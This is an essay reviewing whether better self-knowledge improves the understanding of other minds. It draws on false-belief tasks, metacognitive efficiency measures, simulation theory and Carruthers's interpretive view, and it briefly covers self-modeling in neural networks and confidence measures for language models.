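# Whether better self-modeling yields better modeling of others, in minds and machines

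## What self-modeling and modeling others are, and how each is measured

Self-modeling is the use of a representation of one's own states, dispositions or likely behavior to predict or control what one does. Modeling others means working out what someone else believes, wants, feels or knows. Psychologists call this mindreading, theory of mind or mentalizing, which mean much the same thing. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked how self-modeling and modeling others relate. Machine-learning researchers have taken up the question more recently, because they can add a self-model to an artificial network and see what changes.

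The everyday assumption is that people who know themselves well understand other people well. Wu, Fung and Mobbs (2022), in *Mentalizing During Social Interaction*, describe a recurring idea in psychology that metacognition, the monitoring and judging of one's own mental processes, is a necessary part of inferring what others think. That is one version of the assumption. There are at least four, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

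- The prerequisite claim is that nobody can understand other minds without knowing their own. If so, people who lack self-knowledge should always fail at mindreading. One well-documented person with very poor self-knowledge and good mindreading would count heavily against it.
- The improvement claim is that better self-knowledge produces better mindreading. Testing it takes an intervention: train some people (or networks) in self-knowledge, train others in something equally demanding, then test both groups on reading others.
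- The common-ability claim is that both rest on a single capacity. Damage, distraction or training that changes one should then change the other, in either direction, even after researchers allow for general intelligence and language.
- The predictability claim is that self-modeling makes an agent easier for others to predict. Here the scores have to come from the observers. Researchers would give them equal evidence about agents with and without self-models and compare how well they predict each kind.

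These claims can be true in almost any combination. Perhaps mindreading requires a minimum of self-knowledge but doesn't improve with more, in which case the prerequisite claim is true and the improvement claim is false. Or self-knowledge might improve mindreading without being necessary for it.

A correlation between self-knowledge and mindreading scores is equally consistent with self-knowledge being a prerequisite for mindreading, self-knowledge helping mindreading, and both relying on a common ability. It is also consistent with mindreading influencing self-knowledge, or with some people being good at tests in general. Wu and colleagues found correlations of 0.45 and 0.55 (1 would be perfect) between the two in online samples of 332 and 417 people. But both scores came from one questionnaire, on which people rated how much insight they have into their own actions and how good they are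 at telling what others think. Anyone with a high opinion of their own mind will agree with both. The questionnaire also has a scale for how readable people believe they are to others, not how readable they actually are.

### What there is to know about oneself

People can learn about their own minds in the same ways they learn about anyone else's, such as from psychology textbooks or records of past behavior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection*, introspection is usually seen as an additional way to learn about one's own mind that nobody else can use. On this account, someone who learns they are angry by seeing their face in a mirror has not introspected, though philosophers disagree about what more introspection requires. Such a method would give a person privileged access, meaning that they know themselves better than an observer with the same outward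 evidence does. A self-model requires neither introspection nor privileged access. For example, a man may predict that he will be late tomorrow purely because he is always late, and his wife can make the same prediction on the same grounds.

Self-knowledge also includes knowing different things about oneself, such as whether an answer one has just given is right, whether a tight chest means fear or anger, what one's attitude to a colleague is, whether one is a patient person, and what one will do next week. Someone good at one of these may not be good at the others, so a claim about "better self-knowledge" needs to specify which kind. Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, distinguish "local" confidence in a single decision from "global" beliefs about one's abilities, and review evidence that people with more compulsive traits had higher confidence in individual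 decisions but lower confidence in their overall performance.

### Tests of mindreading

The best-known test is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In the story, a boy called Maxi leaves some chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is gone, his mother moves it to a drawer. When Maxi comes back, the experimenter asks the child being tested where Maxi will look for the chocolate. The right answer is the cupboard, because Maxi never saw the move. The experimenter also asks control questions (where is the chocolate now? where did Maxi put it?) to check that the child has followed the story. Another version tests whether children can report their own earlier false belief. The child says that a crayon box must hold crayons, opens it, finds candies, and is then asked what they thought was inside before looking.

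Maxi's belief has to be false because, if the chocolate had stayed put, a child could predict where he would search just by knowing where the chocolate is, without thinking about his mind. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies and found that performance improved steeply with age. Children up to about 41 months old did worse than chance, systematically choosing the object's real location, and children from about 48 months did better than chance.

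Researchers disagree about how well the false-belief task measures mindreading. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, point out that the child must also follow two characters, remember two locations and resist answering with the object's real location. Three-year-olds fail a similar task about an outdated photograph, which involves no beliefs. Children also understand a good deal about minds before they pass the false-belief task. Two-year-olds who want a toy from a high shelf name it and gesture towards it more often if their parent was out of the room when it was put there. Bloom and German conclude that we learn a lot about a child's understanding of minds when the child passes the task, but little when the child fails.

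The second half of that conclusion now looks less certain. Neuroscience News' *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs* describes experiments that add a third, empty box. If young children understood what Maxi believes, they should pick the box where he left the chocolate, but they split evenly between that box and the other empty one. Children would be expected to split this way if they reasoned only that Maxi did not see the move and so will look in the wrong place. With two boxes, the same reasoning always gives the right answer.

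Older children and adults need harder tests. In the Strange Stories test, a researcher reads out short vignettes involving deception, misunderstanding or double bluff and asks why a character acted as they did. In the Silent Film test, the questions follow film clips. *Mentalizing difficulties are transdiagnostic* reports that an accurate explanation in terms of mental states earns 2 points, a partly correct one 1, and an irrelevant one 0. *Using Fiction to Assess Mental State Understanding* introduced a test for adults based on a short story, designed to detect subtle individual differences as well as clinical impairments.

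These tests do not agree well with one another. *Empirical Failures of the Claim*, a critical review of the idea that autistic people lack a theory of mind, reports an average correlation of only 0.089 across 27 samples between Strange Stories and a popular test of reading emotion from photographs of eyes. Either one of the two is a poor test or they measure different things. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* favors the second explanation, arguing that mindreading has several varieties and that the usual definition is too vague to separate them. An association between self-knowledge and "theory of mind" may therefore appear with one test but not with another.

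Quesque and Rossetti, as cited in *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety*, hold that a real test must make people attribute mental states and keep the other person's state apart from their own. The second condition matters a great deal when the question also involves self-knowledge. Without it, a sad viewer can get full marks on a sad character by projecting their own mood onto the character. Projection differs from simulation, in which people apply their own reasoning to the other person's situation. The false-belief task meets both conditions, since the child knows where the chocolate is and Maxi does not.

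### Confidence and its efficiency

The most exact measures of self-knowledge concern confidence. People make many small decisions, such as which of two patches has more dots, and rate how sure they are after each one. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish three properties of these ratings. Bias is a tendency to give high or low ratings overall. Sensitivity is how well the ratings distinguish the person's right answers from their wrong ones. Efficiency is sensitivity relative to how well the person does the task. This adjustment is needed because an easier task raises sensitivity even when the person's self-knowledge is no better.

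The calculation starts from d′, a measure of how well a person tells two kinds of stimulus apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard-deviation units. Suppose Anna answers "right" on 77% of the trials where the right-hand patch has more dots, and on 23% of those where it has fewer. Her d′ is about 0.75 − (−0.75) = 1.5. Next comes meta-d′, which is the d′ that an ideal observer, whose confidence used all the evidence behind each choice, would need in order to produce Anna's pattern of ratings. Statistical software estimates it; say it comes to 1.2. Her metacognitive efficiency is then

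meta-d′ / d′ = 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8

so about a fifth of the evidence behind her choices fails to reach her confidence. Suppose Ben has a d′ of 2.5 and a meta-d′ of 1.5. His ratings separate right from wrong better than Anna's do, but his efficiency is only 0.6. His ratings have the edge because he is so much better at the dots, and about two fifths of the evidence behind his choices fails to reach his confidence, against a fifth for Anna.

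Metacognitive efficiency can differ sharply between domains in the same people, so self-knowledge has separate parts even within confidence judgments. *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* reports that patients with damage at the front of the prefrontal cortex averaged 0.46 on a perceptual task, against 0.88 for healthy controls, but 1.04 on a memory task, against 1.09 for controls.

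The ratio meta-d′/d′ has its own problem, which is low reliability across days. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on existing datasets. With 400 trials per person, scores from odd and even trials correlated above 0.96 on every measure, but the test-retest reliability of meta-d′/d′ across days was only 0.42. This limits any correlation a study can observe between the ratio and mindreading. By the standard correction formula, the observed correlation equals the true one times the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. *Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations* lists an internal consistency of 0.63 for a revised Strange Stories test in a nonclinical sample. If we take these two figures at face value, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about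 0.26, which a small study could easily miss.

High efficiency does not prove introspection either. If some trials are visibly harder than others, people can lower their confidence on the hard ones. Katyal and Fleming note that this inflates the score. An onlooker who saw the same dots could use the same cue.

Knowledge of one's own feelings is even harder to measure, because there are no correct answers to check reports against. Researchers usually measure alexithymia, a trait marked by difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings, by having people rate statements about how well they do so. These ratings depend on the self-knowledge they are meant to measure. Katyal and Fleming use memory questionnaires to illustrate the general problem. A person with a good memory and good insight will report a good memory, but so may a person with a poor memory and too little insight to notice.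 Similarly, someone who is badly out of touch with their feelings may report no difficulty. A low alexithymia score is therefore weak evidence of emotional self-knowledge, and a high score might reflect low confidence as much as low ability.

### The machine counterparts

With artificial networks the experimenter can at least check the answer. The most literal self-model is a network that predicts its own activations, the numbers its internal units produce as it works. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify images or film reviews and to do this at the same time, by minimizing

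L = w_c L_c + (w_s / n)(â − a)²

where L_c is the classification error, a the n activations in question, â the network's prediction of them, and the two weights w_c and w_s set how much each task counts. Training can shrink the second term by improving the prediction, or by making the activations simpler and so easier to predict. The predictability claim grows out of that second possibility. Premakumar and colleagues did find simpler networks, but they measured complexity and did not test whether another agent could predict those networks better. A self-model can have other targets. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) has a network predict what a change to its own structure would do to its function.

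Language models can rate their confidence much as people do. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave three models from 2025 thousands of two-way choices, such as whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and found efficiencies from about 0.65 to 0.90. Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that this ratio can't be computed for open-ended questions, because they offer no two-way choice from which to compute d′. Cacioli instead measures how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct is removed by knowing the model's confidence. On one set of trivia questions, that share ran from 0.15 to 0.30 across four small models. The confidence signal is the average probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, which Cacioli calls a measure of fluency. This signal can separate right answers from wrong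 ones without the model representing itself in any way.

A more demanding test asks a language model to predict how it would answer a question, then compares the prediction with the answer it gives when asked the question separately. Agreement alone is weak evidence of self-modeling, because many models give the same answers. Careful studies therefore add a cross-prediction control, in which a second model, given the same data about the first, also tries to predict the first model's answers.

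Modeling others is measured by having one agent predict another's knowledge, attention or next action and scoring the prediction against the truth. When the other agent is the person typing, this is called user modeling, and it means inferring what that user knows, wants, feels or will do. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) offers two explanations of why networks that model their own attention might cooperate better. They may use some of that skill to predict their partners, or they may become more regular and so easier for their partners to predict. Either would raise a team's joint score, so each agent has to be scored separately to tell the two apart.

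## The view that we understand others by starting from ourselves

To work out how a friend feels after a divorce, we might imagine getting divorced, or remember our own. *Using Ourselves to Understand Others* (Cambridge University Press) reports that having been through something similar makes it easier to take another person's perspective, but that people who often brood over their own experiences are less likely to consider anyone else's point of view. The developmental psychologist Andrew Meltzoff and the philosopher Alvin Goldman have each built a theory on the idea that we start from ourselves.

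Meltzoff's "like me" hypothesis explains in three steps how infants come to understand others. First, babies notice that some movements they see match movements they can make, which Meltzoff infers from newborns who copy adults sticking out their tongues. Second, they learn from their own experience that certain movements go with certain states, for example that reaching for a toy goes with wanting it. Third, they assume that people who move as they do have similar states, so they take a woman who reaches for a toy to want it. Meltzoff tested whether babies use their own experience to interpret other people by having them wear blindfolds and then watch blindfolded adults. Researchers dispute whether newborns really imitate, but the later steps could still be right if babies find the match between themselves and others in some other way. Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, opposes Goldman's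 theory but allows that children may need a mechanism of this kind before they can build up general knowledge about minds.

If Meltzoff is right, people need first-person experience to understand others. But nearly everyone has reached for things and wanted them, so it doesn't follow that adults who know themselves unusually well will be unusually good at reading other people. Goldman's theory, which also covers adults, comes closer to implying that they will.

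### Simulation step by step

Suppose Nora wants to predict whether her brother will take an umbrella to work. She has heard that it will rain and he hasn't. According to simulation theory, she does the following:

1. She sets aside her own situation, including her belief that it will rain.
2. She imagines his, which means pretending to expect a dry day and to hate carrying things.
3. She runs her own decision-making on these pretend beliefs and desires, and it produces a pretend decision to leave the umbrella at home.
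4. She identifies the result as a decision, and not as a wish or a worry.
5. She attributes that decision to her brother.

Nora's decision-making runs "off-line", meaning that her pretend decision doesn't make her leave her own umbrella behind. If she fails to set aside her own belief about the rain, it affects the simulation and she predicts that he will take the umbrella.

The main rival to this view is theory-theory, which holds that people predict one another from general knowledge about minds, much of it tacit. Nora would apply a rule such as "people who expect a dry day leave their umbrellas at home". Saxe compares the two approaches to two ways of predicting where an inner tube will land when it flies off a waterslide. One can reason from a theory of motion, or send a miniature tube down a scale model of the slide.

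The best argument for simulation is that it is economical. People already have a decision-making process, and everyone else's works in much the same way. Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, asks why a brain would build a general theory of systems like itself when it could use itself as a stand-in for them. Rules about people also have endless exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), which Gordon co-wrote, gives the example of a boy who is happy every time he finds a dollar. We can easily think of days when a dollar wouldn't cheer him up, seemingly by imagining his situation rather than consulting a longer rule.

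Some evidence also suggests that imagination reuses the mechanisms of ordinary mental life. Some patients with brain damage fail to notice the left half of what is in front of them and also leave out the left half of scenes they imagine. This is good evidence for vision, but the case for beliefs is weaker. According to the encyclopedia entry, there is little direct evidence that imagined beliefs come from the same mechanism as real ones.

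The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that simulation is really a form of theorizing. If I imagine being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what I imagine depends on what I know about bridges, and he saw no reason why imagining being you should be different. Goldman and another simulationist, Jane Heal, replied that I am not much like a bridge but I am a lot like you, so I can run the process itself and see the result. Nora doesn't have to believe that her brother's mind works like hers, as long as it does. This seems a good reply, but it makes the method depend on similarity. When two people would respond differently to the same situation, simulation will mislead unless something corrects it.

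### Using oneself as a model without having a model of oneself

If your neighbor's oven is the same as yours, you can find out how long it takes to bake a loaf by baking one in your own. You are using your oven as a model of your neighbor's, and you can do this without a model of how your own oven works. In the same way, Nora can use her own decision-making to simulate someone else's without any representation of how she makes decisions. So simulation theory could be entirely right even if people who know themselves better are no better at understanding others.

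Self-knowledge might come in at the fourth step, where Nora has to identify what her simulation produced. Goldman thinks this takes introspection, which he describes as detecting a state's neural properties and sorting the state into a category, such as belief or disgust. For example, a man who sees a woman wrinkle her nose feels faint disgust himself, categorizes it as disgust through introspection, and attributes disgust to her. If he is bad at telling his own disgust from his own anger, he may attribute anger to her even if he simulated her well. On Goldman's account, introspection is therefore a prerequisite for reading others by simulation, and it is plausible that better introspection would improve the reading. Some patients lose both the ability to feel an emotion and the ability to recognize it in faces, which is evidence that people simulate, but not that they introspect the result.

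Gordon, who helped to found simulation theory in 1986, rejects the introspective step. He builds on the philosopher Gareth Evans's observation that to find out whether you believe Manchester is bigger than Sheffield, you ask yourself whether it is bigger, rather than looking inward. Gordon thinks we can do the same inside a simulation. Nora imagines the world as it is for her brother, asks whether it will rain in that world, and concludes that he believes it won't, without inspecting any state of her own.

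In recent work, Gordon proposes that the brain uses one set of facts both for planning its own actions and for interpreting other people's, and by default doesn't mark whose facts they are. He compares this to video compression, which treats each frame as a copy of the last and stores only the changes. Treating someone as knowing a fact then takes no extra steps. Treating them as ignorant means disconnecting that fact, and treating them as having a false belief also means putting something else in its place. For Maxi, whose mother moved his chocolate from the cupboard to the drawer while he was out, a child has to replace "the chocolate is in the drawer" with "the chocolate is in the cupboard". Gordon argues that these extra steps explain why young children and some other primates can attribute knowledge but not belief.

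People can use the same machinery to explain actions as well as predict them. The brain runs its planning in reverse, looking for the goals and facts that would have led it to act as the other person did. Some small neural networks infer another agent's goal this way, using the policy that chooses their own actions. As Gordon acknowledges, the psychologists who developed reverse planning proposed that people invert a theory of how planning works, but accepted that a simulation account would fit their data equally well.

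The philosopher Peter Carruthers objects that Evans's trick works for only a narrow range of mental states. Nora may learn what her brother believes by asking whether it will rain, but she can't learn from any question about the weather that he is merely wondering about it. *Simulation Theory With or Without Introspection* defends Gordon with a thinner notion of introspection taken from Wittgenstein, on which "I'm afraid" expresses fear and doesn't report an inner observation. If that is right, people do identify their own states, but training may do little to improve their ability to do so.

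Goldman's and Gordon's versions have different implications for whether self-knowledge helps us understand others. On Goldman's version, someone who misidentifies their own states will also misidentify other people's. On Gordon's, Nora predicts her brother well because she notices that he hasn't heard the forecast, which is knowledge about him rather than herself.

### What better self-knowledge is worth to someone who projects

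If self-knowledge does feed into predictions about others, as Goldman thinks, how much would improving it help? In the simplest case, pure projection, a person works out what they would do and predicts that the other person will do the same. Suppose there are two options, such as accepting or refusing an offer. Let *a* be the chance that the predictor is right about their own response, and *s* the chance that the other person responds as the predictor really would.

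The prediction comes out right in two ways. The predictor can be right about themselves while the other person responds the same way, or wrong about themselves while the other person responds differently, in which case the two mismatches cancel out. If errors about oneself are independent of whether the other person differs, then

accuracy = *as* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*)

Here is what happens when *a* rises from 0.7 to 0.9:

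| Chance that the other person responds the same way (*s*) | Accuracy at *a* = 0.7 | Accuracy at *a* = 0.9 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.74 | +0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.34 | −0.08 |

Each point of improvement in *a* adds 2*s* − 1 points of accuracy. If someone responds as you do 80% of the time, a 20-point gain in self-knowledge makes your predictions of them only 12 points more accurate. If they usually respond differently, better self-knowledge makes your predictions worse, because your mistakes about yourself sometimes led you to the right answer about them.

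The assumption of independence also matters. A timid man might think he is as bold as everybody else. Suppose he is right about himself 80% of the time, other people respond as he does 80% of the time, and he is wrong about himself exactly when he differs from them. His projections would then always be right. If he came to know himself perfectly and kept projecting, his accuracy would fall from 100% to 80%.

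There are also two reasons why *a* might be low, and better introspection could fix only the first. Nora might misread the result of her simulation. Or the simulation might not match what she would really do, as when someone who has just had a large lunch tries to imagine shopping while hungry.

People can do better than pure projection if they know how typical they are. Someone who knows that *s* is 0.3 can predict that others will do the opposite of what they would do themselves, and will be right with probability 0.58 when *a* is 0.7 and 0.66 when *a* is 0.9. Better self-knowledge again improves accuracy, but only when combined with knowledge of how other people respond.

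### Egocentric errors, and whether they are errors

If people understand others by starting from themselves, and setting their own state aside takes effort, their mistakes should be biased towards their own perspective. Simulationists count this as a successful prediction of their view. The standard example is the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of both children and adults to overestimate how much of their knowledge others share. In 2004 the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues reported evidence that people anchor on their own view and then adjust away from it, usually not far enough. As expected if adjustment takes effort, participants took longer to judge that someone else would see a thing differently than that they would see it the same way. Their judgments were also more egocentric when they were hurried and less so when they were paid for accuracy.

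Starting from ourselves does not prove simulation, however. A theory-theorist can say that people hold a theory of minds and start by assuming that others know the same facts they do. Gordon quotes a 2020 message in which Saxe agrees that we mostly explain actions by plain facts and bring in mental states as corrections. So both sides accept a self-centered starting point but disagree about the mental process that follows.

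It is also not obvious that projecting one's own responses onto others is a mistake. *The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) reported four studies in which people thought their own responses were relatively common. In the most famous one, as the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes it, researchers asked students to carry a sign around campus. Both those who agreed and those who refused thought that a clear majority of others would do the same. The two groups can't both have been right, and many psychologists concluded that projection is irrational.

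The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that it needn't be. Your own choice is evidence about what people do, in the form of a sample of one. Suppose a student starts with no idea how many others would carry the sign and treats every percentage as equally likely. If the student then observes *n* people, of whom *k* agree, the best estimate of the share who would agree is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

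A student who knows only that they agreed should estimate that 2/3 of students would agree, and one who knows only that they refused should estimate 1/3. Their estimates differ by 33 percentage points, though both have reasoned correctly. In *The False Consensus Effect and Overconfidence*, Dawes and Mulford (1996) found that people who believed more strongly that most others were like them also predicted others' responses more accurately.

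Projection works on average because most people are, by definition, in the majority. Suppose 70% of people would accept an offer and each person predicts what a random stranger would do. Then *s* is 0.7 for someone who would accept and 0.3 for someone who would refuse. The average over everyone is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and with two options it can never fall below 0.5. So better self-knowledge would slightly help a population of people who rely only on projection. With *s* at 0.58, raising *a* from 0.7 to 0.9 adds about 3 points of accuracy overall, though people in the minority would become less accurate. The gain would be larger for friends and spouses if they are more alike than strangers, as they may well be.

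People also project more than Dawes's argument can justify. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, had 122 students agree or disagree with 40 statements from a personality test and then estimate what percentage of adults would agree with each. For all 40 statements, the students who agreed gave a higher average estimate than those who disagreed, as Dawes would expect. But the students' errors also correlated positively with their own answers (0.16 on average), whereas purely statistical reasoning should have given a correlation of about zero. Warning students about the bias, showing them the true percentage after each estimate, or doing both made no significant difference.

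In another of their experiments, students still showed the bias after learning that 20 randomly chosen people had all responded the same way. By the formula above, a student's own response should then shift the estimate by only about 4 percentage points (from 21/23 to 22/23). People apparently give their own response far more weight than one more stranger's.

### Errors that projection cannot explain

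Saxe objects to simulation theory by pointing to mistakes about other minds that don't lean towards the self. Saxe argues that our mistakes are systematic, like those of someone who relies on a false theory of motion and keeps missing on the same side. Someone who uses a scale model of a waterslide will also be wrong sometimes, but those errors should scatter around the right answer.

Her best example is an experiment by the psychologist Ted Ruffman. A child and an adult sit in front of a round dish of red and green beads and a square dish of yellow ones. Both watch as a hidden bead is moved from the round dish into a bag, but only the child knows that it is green. The child is then asked what color the adult thinks it is. A child who simulated the adult's ignorance should say that the adult doesn't know, and a child who projected their own knowledge should say green. The children overwhelmingly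 said red. Even a child who imagined having to guess would say red only about half the time. The result makes sense if the children were applying a rule that people who don't know something get it wrong. The same rule would explain the false-belief experiments with a third box, in which young children split evenly between the two boxes that didn't hold the chocolate.

Adults make comparable mistakes. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked married people how often they were responsible for various good and bad events in the marriage, and how their spouse would answer. People claimed about as much responsibility for bad events as for good ones, but expected their spouses to claim more of the good and less of the bad. If they had projected their own approach onto their spouses, they would have expected them to be equally even-handed.

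Simulationists usually reply that the process is fine but people give it the wrong inputs, as when Nora forgets to set the forecast aside. Saxe accepts this explanation for the curse of knowledge. For the beads, she answers that simulationists have to explain why the inputs are wrong in exactly the way that produces "red", and she seems to be right about this.

Another reply limits what simulation has to explain. Heal restricts it to transitions between thoughts that make rational sense, such as going from wanting sushi and knowing who sells it to deciding to order some. Predicting how a drug will affect someone's mood falls outside this limit because it takes facts about the drug. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, who first used the argument from error against simulation, later proposed a similar limit. They noted that people predict one another's inductive inferences well and one another's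 biased decisions badly. They suggested presuming that mindreading is simulation when it is accurate and not when it is inaccurate. Saxe disagrees, because a rough theory can also be right most of the time, which is why people would keep using it. Accuracy alone therefore can't show which method someone used.

That leaves a hybrid, in which general beliefs about minds help choose a simulation's inputs and correct its outputs. Saxe grants that a hybrid could explain all of these errors, though it would lose much of the simplicity that made simulation attractive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most researchers now think that simulation and theory both matter, but the evidence doesn't settle how much each contributes. A hybrid also makes it easier to see how people could know themselves well and still misread others. The husbands and wives in Kruger and Gilovich's study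 judged their own part in the marriage even-handedly but misjudged their spouses because of their beliefs about people in general.

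## The rival views: self-knowledge built from mindreading, and two separate abilities

Goldman's version of simulation theory requires that people can identify their own states by introspection. Peter Carruthers thinks nobody can do this for beliefs, desires, decisions and other attitudes. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, Carruthers (2011) argues that we work out what we think the same way we work out what others think, by interpreting evidence with our capacity for mindreading. If so, self-knowledge comes from mindreading, rather than the other way round as people usually assume. Other researchers hold that knowing oneself and reading others are largely separate abilities, so getting better at one needn't improve the other.

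### Carruthers's argument

Suppose a friend asks Nora whether she wants to move to Glasgow for a job. The sentence "I'd miss everyone" goes through her head, she pictures her street, and her spirits sink. She answers that she doesn't want to go. On Carruthers's theory, she inferred this from the sentence, the picture and the feeling, even though it seems to her that she knew it directly. She would infer what her brother wanted in much the same way if he said the same sentence in a gloomy voice.

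The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People have a mindreading faculty, which attributes attitudes to others.
2. The same faculty produces all our knowledge of our own attitudes.
3. The faculty works only from sensory information. Some of this comes from the outside world. The rest comes from within, because the brain "globally broadcasts" inner speech and mental images, meaning that it makes them available to many of its systems at once.
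4. Beliefs, desires and decisions are not themselves sensory, so the faculty never receives them directly.
5. It therefore has to infer our own attitudes from sensory evidence, just as it infers other people's.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so critics have to reject one of them. Most deny that all knowledge of minds comes from a single faculty. They think people have some other way of knowing at least some of their own attitudes.

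On Carruthers's view, we can still know ourselves better than we know strangers. Nora has privileged access in one sense, because only she can hear her own inner speech. But this just gives her more evidence, which she has to interpret as she would any other.

Carruthers suggests that self-knowledge seems direct because the mindreading faculty contains two simple rules: if you think you are in a mental state, you are in it, and if you think you aren't, you aren't. These rules save effort, but they also keep us from noticing that we are interpreting ourselves. When someone else makes an ambiguous remark, we may stop to wonder whether they are joking or lying, but we accept our first interpretation of our own inner speech because the rules leave no room for doubt about it.

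A philosopher's reply printed under Carruthers's essay raises a difficulty. Suppose I say to myself "university fees should not be raised" and conclude that I believe it. The conclusion is justified only if I usually believe what I say to myself. But how could I have learned that without sometimes being able to check my beliefs directly? I think Carruthers could fairly answer that I learned the rule from other people, who mostly act as if they believe what they sincerely say. I can also see whether my own actions fit what I say to myself.

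If Carruthers is right, the common-ability claim is true for attitudes, and anyone who becomes a better mindreader should also know their own attitudes better. It's less clear that better self-knowledge would improve mindreading. Nora might improve her self-knowledge just by paying more attention to her inner speech, and she would learn nothing about her brother from that.

### Sincere mistakes about one's own mind

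Carruthers's main evidence is that people confabulate, which means that they sincerely attribute to themselves thoughts that they almost certainly never had.

The classic cases come from a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, 52 members of the public judged which of four pairs of stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of people chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson also noted that outsiders who only heard an experiment described tended to suggest the same causes as the people who had taken part. That is what we would expect if both groups were drawing on common beliefs about why people do things. (Language models' descriptions of themselves raise a similar worry, since many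 would fit any model.)

Nichols and Stich discuss another of these cases in *Reading One's Own Mind*. Participants received electric shocks of increasing strength. Some had first taken a placebo that they were told would cause palpitations, irregular breathing and butterflies in the stomach. They tolerated stronger shocks than the others, presumably because they blamed the pill for symptoms the shocks caused. Most of them denied that the pill had made any difference.

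Neither experiment shows that people must interpret themselves to know their attitudes. Nichols and Stich distinguish between detecting a mental state and reasoning about it. The stocking-choosers correctly detected that they preferred the pair on the right, but they were wrong about what caused the preference. Even someone with perfect access to her beliefs and desires would need a theory to work out which ones made her act, so mistakes about causes are compatible with direct access to attitudes.

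Choice blindness seems to go further. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed the swap at the time on only 13% of these trials, and including those who later claimed to have noticed raised the figure to no more than 26%. Some participants explained their choice by a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

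These participants were wrong about which face they had preferred, as well as why. But they had chosen a few seconds earlier and may have forgotten the original face. The photograph they were holding was strong evidence of which one they had picked, especially if they didn't suspect the experimenter of switching it. They may also have liked the face they were now looking at, in which case what they said about their present attitude was true. So the experiment shows that people readily reconstruct a recent choice from misleading evidence, but it leaves open whether they could detect an attitude while they had it.

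Carruthers relies more on experiments about current attitudes. In a typical one, students who strongly oppose higher tuition fees write an essay in favor of them. The researchers make one group feel they have little choice and the other feel they are writing freely, for example by having them sign a statement saying so. Afterwards, only the free-choice group reports weaker opposition to higher fees, or even support for them. The two groups' essays are usually equally good, so the arguments alone can't explain the change.

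Carruthers thinks the students feel bad because their mindreading systems interpret what they have done as freely choosing to do something bad. When they get the questionnaire, they mentally try out possible answers and pick the one that feels right, which is an answer that makes the essay seem less bad. After saying that they don't much mind higher fees, they believe their own answer and feel better. If the researchers first ask how important the issue is, students say it is unimportant, then report the same opposition to the increase as before. Carruthers argues that students with direct access to their real opinion would notice that they were lying, which ought to make them feel worse.

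The students may instead change their minds and then report the new opinion accurately. Carruthers replies that they change their answers only if someone gives them the chance to express a view, and that he knows of no plausible way for a question to create a new belief. This seems the weakest step in his argument, because people often make up their minds when someone asks them a question, particularly about how strongly they feel, and discomfort about the essay could affect what they decide. It would help to know whether the new opinion also affects what students do later, when nobody is asking.

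Researchers design these experiments to mislead people, so even a large number of them can't show how often people are wrong about themselves in ordinary life. To show that self-knowledge has no special authority, researchers would have to compare people's accuracy about themselves with their accuracy about others. But Carruthers's view doesn't require self-knowledge to be inaccurate. Vision depends on much unconscious inference and is usually right, and the same could be true of our interpretations of ourselves.

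### One developing theory for self and other

The psychologist Alison Gopnik reached a similar conclusion from research on children. In *How we know our minds* (1993), she points out that many three-year-olds are consistently wrong about mental states they were in moments earlier. A child who has just discovered that a crayon box holds candies will often say that they thought so all along. Three-year-olds have similar trouble with other people's mental states. At about four, children begin to understand beliefs as representations, which can be wrong, and this changes how they describe both their own minds and other people's.

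Gopnik concludes that children develop a theory of how minds work, somewhat as scientists do, and apply it to everyone, including themselves. She compares the impression that we perceive our own minds directly to the experience of an expert, who may seem to see an answer at once but relies on years of learning.

Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff, whose "like me" hypothesis starts from infants' own experience, later collected evidence that children come to understand each kind of mental state in themselves and in others at about the same age. In Nichols and Stich's summary, children pass tests about perception before they are three, desires between three and four, and false beliefs at around four. In another example, researchers let children find out what was in a drawer by looking, by being told or from a clue, and then asked them how they knew. Three-year-olds often said they had seen an object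 when someone had told them about it, and they made the same kind of mistake about how another person knew.

A single theory would produce this pattern, but so could other things. To report either Maxi's false belief or their own earlier one, children have to stop themselves from answering with what they now know. If they learn to do that at about four, they will start passing both tests at about the same age, even if they use different mechanisms to identify the two beliefs. Working out where a belief came from, as in the drawer case, is reasoning about causes, which Nichols and Stich think we do the same way for ourselves and others.

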